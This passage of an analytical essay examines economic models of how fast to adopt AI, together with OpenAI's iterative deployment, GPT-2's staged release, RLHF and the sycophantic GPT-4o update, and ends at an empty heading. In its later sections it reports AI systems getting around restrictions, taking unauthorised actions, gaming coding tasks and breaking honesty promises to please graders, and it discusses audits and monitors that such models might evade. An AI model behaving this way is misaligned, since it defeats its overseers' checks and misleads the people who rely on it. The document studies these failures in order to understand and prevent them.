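1 − r > μλη × [r/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)/(ρ − g_N)].

Amounts are measured relative to the new technology's current output, so r is the old technology's output and 1 − r is the gain from switching. The chance of getting stuck in a disaster is η, and the damage is D. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that a stuck sector loses forever, and the second is the value of the damage beyond what the new technology produces. Future amounts are discounted at rate ρ, and the outputs of the old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

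Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and the old technology's growth at 2 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology would get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. A harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. The starting belief of 20 percent is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

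| Year | Belief that the technology is harmful | Share adopting if it grows 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, nobody should use the slower-growing technology for about 18 years. By waiting, people forgo the output it would have produced, but they don't slow its improvement, because the model contains no learning by doing.

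Counterintuitively, the faster-growing technology should take longer to reach full adoption. In one example, a sector in year 30 is deciding whether to switch to a new technology, and a disaster would do damage worth twice the technology's output. If the technology grows at 2.6 percent, the sector should switch, because the gain from switching is 0.165 and the expected loss is 0.150. At 3.8 percent, the gain rises to 0.417 but the expected loss rises to 0.699, so the sector should wait. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth means much larger future losses for a sector stuck with the technology. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

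This second result depends on the growth rate being very close to the discount rate. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of the current loss. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent reduces that to 83 years and reverses the order, so the faster-growing technology should reach full adoption after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The advice to start slowly still holds at the higher discount rate, but faster progress no longer calls for more delay.

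Without regulation, companies would adopt AI sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company counts only the square root of the damage it might cause, so it treats damage of 4 as 2. By year 30, companies would have adopted the slower-growing technology in 92 percent of sectors, while the planner would have allowed it in 29 percent. Companies might also start in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies ignore would correct both problems. A regulator who cannot set a separate tax for each sector could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones for a fixed time.

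### When only use reveals the danger

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability μ, and multiplies second-period amounts by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x, so more adoption makes discovery more likely.

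Suppose first that society can abandon AI. Full adoption brings b − μd in the first period on average. In the second period, society keeps AI only if it has proved harmless, so the expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 0.5. Learning raises that limit to about 0.66. At μ = 0.6, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.36 in the second, so it should adopt AI to learn whether it is harmful, even though it is more likely harmful than not. An early draft of the paper, Gans (2024), has d − δb in the denominator, but that does not follow from the draft's payoffs and would put the limit at 1.73, an impossible probability.

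Now suppose that whoever adopts AI in the first period is stuck with it. Higher adoption makes it more likely that harm comes to light, but also leaves more people unable to escape it. If the planner extends AI to everyone whenever no harm has appeared, the expected total is

x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d] − δμx²(d − b).

The last term is the loss to people who are stuck after harm has come to light. The total is highest at

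x = ½ + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

or at full adoption if this exceeds 1. (The draft's printed formula differs here too, although its payoffs lead to this one.) With the same numbers, full adoption is best only up to μ ≈ 0.34. At μ = 0.4, the planner should start with about 78 percent. The best level then falls to about 41 percent at μ ≈ 0.545, and beyond that point the planner should not adopt AI at all.

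So even when adoption is permanent, a partial trial can be worth running on a technology that is slightly more likely to be harmful than harmless. Participants would bear the loss if the trial went badly, while everyone else would benefit from the warning. The model adds up these gains and losses without accounting for whether the participants agreed.

### How much the pace matters

Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning to the two-period model and calls it "lab learning", because the planner can find harm without any adoption. The next table applies both kinds of learning to the numbers above, assuming the laboratory always finds any harm by the end of the first period.

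| Probability that AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.52 | 100% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 0.4, one planner would choose 100 percent adoption and another would choose none, even if they held the same beliefs about AI's benefits and dangers. Debating how dangerous AI is would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on that. Both should adopt now if adoption is reversible, but otherwise they need to determine whether researchers can find the harm in a laboratory.

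The laboratory also has to be good enough at detecting harm. At μ = 0.4, waiting for its results is better than adopting at once only if it would detect harm at least 56 percent of the time. Below that rate, a clean result is too weak as evidence of safety to justify delaying the benefits.

In this example, the pace of adoption matters less than the conditions. With permanent adoption and learning from use, the best starting level of 78 percent yields an expected total of 0.40, while adopting everywhere yields 0.38. A perfect laboratory would raise the total to 0.54, and the ability to undo adoption would raise it to 0.74. Being able to undo adoption therefore adds about 19 times as much as fine-tuning its pace.

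The conditions that hold for AI probably differ from one kind of harm to another. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when what they test behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs, building materials and the physical safety of products, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, yet help them over the longer term as a personal tutor, and a short trial could pick up only the first effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes further, saying that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn".

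Gans uses schools as an example of a harm that laboratories misjudge, and Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of adoption that cannot be undone. If both are right, schools belong in the table's second column of results, where the best policy is often a large but incomplete trial. A model's ability to help someone attack a computer network is better suited to laboratory testing, since testers can set up a network and have the model try to attack it. A single date for "adopting AI" makes little sense if one system poses both kinds of risk.

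How easily AI adoption can be reversed also depends partly on policy. A school that keeps its old teaching materials and exams can drop an AI tutor more easily than one that has thrown them away. People can also come to depend on a particular AI model, which makes it harder to withdraw even when the software is easy to switch off.

### Testing on a limited group

Instead of choosing between a laboratory and the whole market, a developer can first release a system to a limited group. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study such trials, which they call beta tests. In their model the chance that a trial with m people yields useful information is

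(m/κ)^α for m below κ,

and certainty above that. Here κ is the smallest number of people that guarantees an answer, and α, which is below 1, measures how much the answer depends on the size of the trial. When α is close to 0, a tiny trial settles the question almost as a laboratory would. When α is close to 1 and κ is the whole population, the chance of learning rises in proportion to use, as in Gans's model.

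The best trial size depends on κ. Suppose α = ½ and the expected loss from including one more person now equals the expected later gain per person from having the answer. If testing on 1 percent of the population is enough to guarantee an answer, the regulator should test on 1 percent. If only universal use would guarantee an answer, the regulator should test on 25 percent, with an even chance of learning nothing.

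Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. A regulator permits full release immediately if the expected harm is small enough, and otherwise requires a trial of limited size. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little tax and releases too much. A tax set in advance could correct for that optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would then have a reason to feign pessimism.

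Limits on the size of the trial avoid this problem, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. But the regulator does need a good estimate of the danger, since Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. They also assume that the harm seen in the short run equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a trial can mislead in either direction but not systematically. Harms that appear only after years of use, or only once nearly everyone has adopted AI, would break that assumption and make AI look safer in a trial than it is.

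The paper treats permanent release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight. Testing then has no value, and the regulator compares expected benefits with expected harm. This is too simple for a gradual rollout because an irreversible partial release can still inform the decision about the remaining people, as Gans's 78 percent figure shows.

Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in a programme called Project Glasswing.

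### What happens if a safer successor is possible

Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's includes a safer successor. In both, a society that gives up AI goes back to the technology it had before. Outside his equations, Gans argues that by the time harm emerges, the dominant design may have progressed so far that switching to a less harmful one is difficult or impossible. He compares this to nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor. Companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few designs because both gain from beating established benchmarks, so he suggests that governments fund AI architectures that nobody is currently developing.

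Such funding would make the first technology easier to abandon, which seems valuable given the numbers above. It would still leave a decision about early use, because that use may affect the successor. A small extension of Gans's reversible example shows how much this effect matters. Suppose a safer successor would be worth 0.5 in the second period, and compare full adoption in the first period with none.

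| Effect of early use on the successor | Condition for early adoption | Highest acceptable μ |
|---|---|---|
| No successor (Gans's model) | 1.9 − 2.9μ > 0 | 0.66 |
| The successor arrives only if people use the first technology | 1.9 − 2.45μ > 0 | 0.78 |
| The successor arrives only if nobody adopts the first technology | 1.9 − 2.9μ > 0.45 | 0.50 |

If early use helps bring about a successor, society can accept a greater risk because it can switch to the successor if the first technology proves harmful. If early use keeps the successor out, adopting means giving up the successor's discounted value of 0.45. The limit on acceptable risk is then 0.50, the same as for a planner who cannot learn from use, so losing the successor cancels the whole value of learning. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Light-water reactors, for example, helped passive designs and hindered others.

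Governments can also prepare to limit the damage, for example by investing in cybersecurity or in support for people who lose their jobs. Gans finds that such preparation partly replaces learning from use. Cutting the damage d from 2 to 1.5 in the reversible example makes AI more attractive overall, but at μ = 0.4 it halves the value of finding out whether AI is harmful, from 0.36 to 0.18.

### Failures too large to learn from

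If adoption can be undone, the worst result of full adoption in Gans's model is one period of damage, from which society learns. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and associated catastrophic risk with a future artificial general intelligence rather than the AI of the time. That distinction has become harder to defend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems and their use in bioterrorism among the reasons to slow down.

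Suppose that a harmful technology, besides its ordinary damage of 2, destroys things worth another 50 the first time it fails. Even if everything else is reversible, full adoption is then worthwhile only if μ is below about 0.036, instead of 0.66. If people could not recover from the failure, nobody would be left to use the lesson. The argument for learning from use therefore applies only as far as early failures are survivable, and it does not justify finding out by experiment whether a system can cause a catastrophe.

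The disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can do great damage, but their planner is risk-neutral, treating a small chance of a huge loss the same as a smaller but certain loss with the same expected value. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the decision to use a technology that might cause extinction depends heavily on how averse people are to risk. Greater risk aversion would strengthen the case for waiting, provided that people learn something by waiting.

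### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, pretraining will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by then. The company wants the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.

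The second pause is a precaution that no incident prompted. The first, earlier the same year, was a response to something Anthropic had learned from running its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

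A six-week delay would achieve almost nothing in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. With their numbers, the belief that the technology is harmful would fall from 20 percent to 19.9 percent. But their planner only waits for news, whereas Anthropic intends to use the time to make its AI model safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices change the odds, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In both economic models, society can learn μ but not change it. A delay that lowers μ could be worth far more than the models imply, depending on what Anthropic's researchers can accomplish in six weeks.

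The six-week delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, based on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks the figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does much of the progress towards more capable models. The six weeks may still help the company prepare for this particular model, but they add little time to address the larger risks.

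Restricting the use of new models in research would have a larger effect. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop further ones, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
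| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and the range around them is wide. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that these proposals would fall far short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain.

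Rivalry makes the comparison with the economic models harder still, because in those models a single planner sets the pace for everyone. Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If one company waits, its competitors can still take the risk it hoped to avoid, and can also win its customers. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

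A shared slowdown might shrink that lead less than it first appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. This argument applies much less to Anthropic's own delay, since Chinese developers can still learn from the models other American companies release.

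## ChatGPT and OpenAI's policy of learning from release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bases much of its safety policy on the idea behind Gans's model, that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. It calls the policy iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems to learn from their use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI applied the policy to the period leading up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

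The policy combines three claims: that use reveals harms nobody foresaw, that society adapts better to a series of steps than to one sudden change, and that small early failures are better than a large late one because they help avoid what OpenAI calls "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the next nine months. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits.

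| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. OpenAI took the small rise at the end as a reason to release the full model and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

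Most of what OpenAI reported learning came from research. Besides the Cornell survey, a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own staff built a program to detect GPT-2's text. The outside partners had access to the full model before its release, so in Gans's terms this was mostly laboratory learning.

The delay did not produce a reliable defence either. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones.

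OpenAI also could not keep the technology to itself. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had made a replica and would publish it. But the AI company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI copied OpenAI's staged approach, so some developers did adapt, though they were a small professional group.

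OpenAI later came to see its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes this "outsized caution" to the company's old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden jump. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. Brundage's reading is better, because GPT-2's four releases, with time for analysis between them, fit OpenAI's description of the policy more closely than the launch of ChatGPT does.

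### Misuse of GPT-3

From June 2020, OpenAI let developers use GPT-3 through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers, so it could watch for misuse and cut off access. It could not cut off access to GPT-2 for people who had already downloaded it.

OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists wrote long articles, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations. The company adjusted its detection systems, filtered the training data of later models more heavily, and built new tests because academic ones did not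 match the misuse it saw.

This is good evidence that developers learn from use, since OpenAI was reporting its own wrong guesses. But the company had foreseen some of these harms and was surprised only by how common they were. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model is able to write medical spam, but they need real use to learn how many people will ask for it. Testing before release also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described subtly false text, illicit advice and other risks that the company had examined while preparing GPT-4 for deployment.

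The original fear about propaganda was more premature than mistaken. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts behind several influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

Developers learn from misuse only if somebody notices it. According to OODA Loop, spammers used an OpenAI model to write messages for about 80,000 websites and went undetected for four months. OpenAI closed the account after an outside security firm told it about the spam.

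### ChatGPT and the race that followed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free web page where anyone could talk to a model. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. That month Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA out of general use, but in February it announced a public one called Bard. A day later, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude more widely in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

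Opinions differ on how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI development. A commenter on Paul Christiano's January 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, replied that ChatGPT had mainly shown people progress they had overlooked, and that they would probably have noticed it by the time GPT-4 was released. He guessed that the launch brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer.

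Both figures are guesses, and neither measures how much rivals shortened their own testing. The release dates are better evidence of that. Companies that had been holding chatbots back released them within months of ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic gave the state of the market as a reason.

OpenAI's rules also came to take competition into account. In 2023 the company named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible reason to release less. In April 2025 it changed its safety framework so that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Its earlier limit was "medium risk".

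A large user base also helps OpenAI stay ahead. In a 2026 newsletter, OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which users bring revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better models that attract more users. Economists would call this increasing returns to adoption. A developer with a safer design would have to compete against this advantage, as the makers of gas-cooled reactors did against light-water reactors.

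ChatGPT is a difficult case for the claim that gradual releases help society adapt. It was a small step for developers, who had been using similar models for months, but most of the public encountered the technology all at once. Christiano argues that holding products back leads people to keep underestimating AI and then react more abruptly. This is plausible and supports frequent releases, but nobody has shown that schools, courts or governments coped better with later models because they had already dealt with ChatGPT. Showing this would require a comparison with places that never had the early versions.

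### How human feedback trains a chatbot

Much of ChatGPT's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model fresh from its initial training continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer a question. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score them. If two answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

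1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Finally, training on many prompts makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. A penalty of strength β discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point. At the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of giving answer A instead of B equal the original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores.

This step can exaggerate small biases. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 55 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference in score of 0.2. If the model gave both kinds of answer equally often before this step and β is 0.05, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 55, and the trained model flatters 98 percent of the time.

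RLHF also made models much more useful. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, an RLHF version of GPT-3, as alignment research, without commercial motives. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

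Before the launch, the new version did well in formal tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it and chose to trust the users. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

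Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when quantitative results are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

The episode is a weaker example of learning from release than it first appears, because OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test beforehand, and its testers had given it a reason to. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* fairly concludes that the company released the update prematurely, despite having promised "rigorous measurement". But OpenAI could not have learned from a test how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.

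The trial with a small group of users gave the wrong result because people tend to like being flattered. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the error in a trial averages zero, but this trial's error was in a predictable direction. A larger trial would have had the same bias and made the wrong result seem more certain.

OpenAI limited the harm by quickly restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. It could do this because the sycophancy was obvious within a weekend and the old version was ready. Retiring GPT-4o altogether later proved much harder. A milder sycophancy that users enjoyed might have stayed in place for months.

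### Does human feedback hide problems?

The researcher John Wentworth had described this danger in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a software executive who pays developers for every reduction in the error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, so the executive sees fewer errors while customers have as many as before. Wentworth argues that RLHF does the same to AI. Raters mark down the faults they notice, so training removes those and favours faults that people overlook. Developers then cannot rely on their usual method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, because the remaining faults are hidden from them.

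He adds that trial and error can fail even when problems aren't being hidden. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test would have shown the harm it did to people over decades of use.

Christiano accepts that RLHF leaves behind some bad behaviour that looks fine. But researchers can still train models without it, or train them with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. He thinks this makes realistic examples of deception and error easier to produce and study. He also doubts that banning RLHF would push companies towards deeper solutions, since they would use cruder fixes instead. Several more ambitious methods share RLHF's machinery, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Christiano sees RLHF as a step towards better methods, and thinks working on it exposes the problems that its successors have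 to solve.

The GPT-4o update gives each of them some support. User ratings had helped to train the model and user approval had helped to clear it for release, so both steps missed the same fault, as Wentworth would expect. But people whose judgement had played no part in the training could still notice it. Expert testers sensed the problem, and OpenAI recognised it within days.

A less visible fault might escape them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents that gave opposite descriptions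 of what the grader rewards. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

They used snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
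| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also influenced the models more as training went on, while the models' choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

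This is indirect evidence about RLHF, because the grader was automated and nobody released these snapshots. But both kinds of training reward a model based on a judgement of its answer, and the result is close to what Wentworth feared. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour, it may learn only that graders check for that behaviour. The study also supports Christiano's point that researchers can learn more by building such systems than by arguing about them. On present evidence, Wentworth was right about what this training can do to a model, but too pessimistic about whether anyone could detect it.

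### Failures found inside the company

In 2026, OpenAI found surprising failures in a model before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for long periods and which a limited number of staff used under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each seemed harmless. The existing tests had missed this behavior because they were designed for shorter tasks.

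OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When staff replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

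OpenAI was judging its own work, but this trial is its best example of use revealing what tests had missed. It also shows that developers can learn from use without releasing a model to the public. The trial was not completely reversible, however. In one case the model published a result outside the company against its instructions, and other people built on that result before OpenAI withdrew it.

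OpenAI has since expressed the same idea in its statements about training. The 2026 newsletter reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened monitoring and security, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now applies such safeguards earlier in training instead of waiting until a release is near.

### The climber and the chalk

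If small failures are useful, preventing them may have a downside. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would still fall, so the friend should refuse and let her break a few bones now.

Their argument about AI has the same form. A serious failure will certainly happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it fails. Since people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

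A small calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose a failure in the first year does damage of 1 and the figure grows by 20 percent a year. If the yearly chance of failure is h, the expected damage from the first failure is

h × [1 + 1.2(1 − h) + 1.2²(1 − h)² + …].

The last column of the table assumes that the danger ends after ten years, either because researchers have solved the problem or because AI has stopped becoming more powerful.

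| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if the danger never ends | Expected damage if it ends after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.63 |
| 10% | unlimited | 1.45 |
| 5% | unlimited | 0.97 |
| 1% | unlimited | 0.24 |

If the danger never ends, the argument holds, and every improvement in safety makes the first failure worse. If the danger eventually ends, small improvements still do harm, but good enough safety reduces the expected damage because the failure may never happen.

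*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives reasons to doubt that safety can get that good. Fallible people have to carry it out, and preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm does not. AI could help with defence, but if defences fell behind even briefly, the result could be disastrous. These serious obstacles make failure likely but not certain. The paper itself examines ways humanity might survive, including two in which something stops AI from becoming more powerful.

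Whether a safety measure works like chalk also depends on the measure. RLHF fits the comparison best, because it removed many small faults and made models more attractive to use. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which AI that seems safe attracts funding and so becomes dangerous sooner. By contrast, a pause in training limits how capable models become while it lasts, and monitoring can reveal a problem earlier, as it did inside OpenAI in 2026.

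They also consider the objection that people learn from failures, and reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That would follow if every climb were the same, but a lesson from one can lower the risk of the next. Their reply is stronger for disasters than for mishaps. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and no sensible policy would allow one just to learn from it. By that definition, neither the GPT-4o update nor OpenAI's internal incidents were failures. Developers can therefore learn from small incidents while trying to prevent large ones, if the small ones come first and resemble the large ones.

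### Bumpers

Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman turns that condition into a plan in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right on the first attempt, so he wants developers to focus on catching their mistakes.

Developers would audit a model during training by several largely independent methods, including inspection of its internal workings as well as its behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it and keep monitoring it, ready to go back if new signs appeared. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed the model gaming its coding tasks, and changes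 to the training partly fixed the problem.

The plan depends on detecting misalignment before it causes irreversible damage. Suppose that audits miss one misaligned model in a hundred, that well-aligned models always pass, and that developers keep trying until a model passes. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99 percent of attempts do, about half of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about 50 attempts on average to get one through. The same audits therefore give good assurance when alignment is fairly easy but almost none when it is very hard. A long run of failed attempts is a warning, and Bowman advises developers to change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

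Repeating the process also weakens the audits, because each retry favours models that can pass them, much as RLHF favours faults that raters overlook. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent set of methods might repeat the process thousands of times without much loss, but one with only two or three could be misled after a handful of rounds. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason to want methods that examine the model's internals, since a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly whenever it expects to be graded.

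Bowman limits the plan to systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Far more capable systems might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of, though he hopes AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. He also acknowledges that rewinding could be slow and expensive, and that the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time to start over.

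## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and dependence on installed AI

Bowman's plan assumes that a developer can withdraw a flawed model and replace it. OpenAI needed two attempts to do this with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update was sycophantic. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, the longest run of any model excluding the original.

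### Two attempts at retirement

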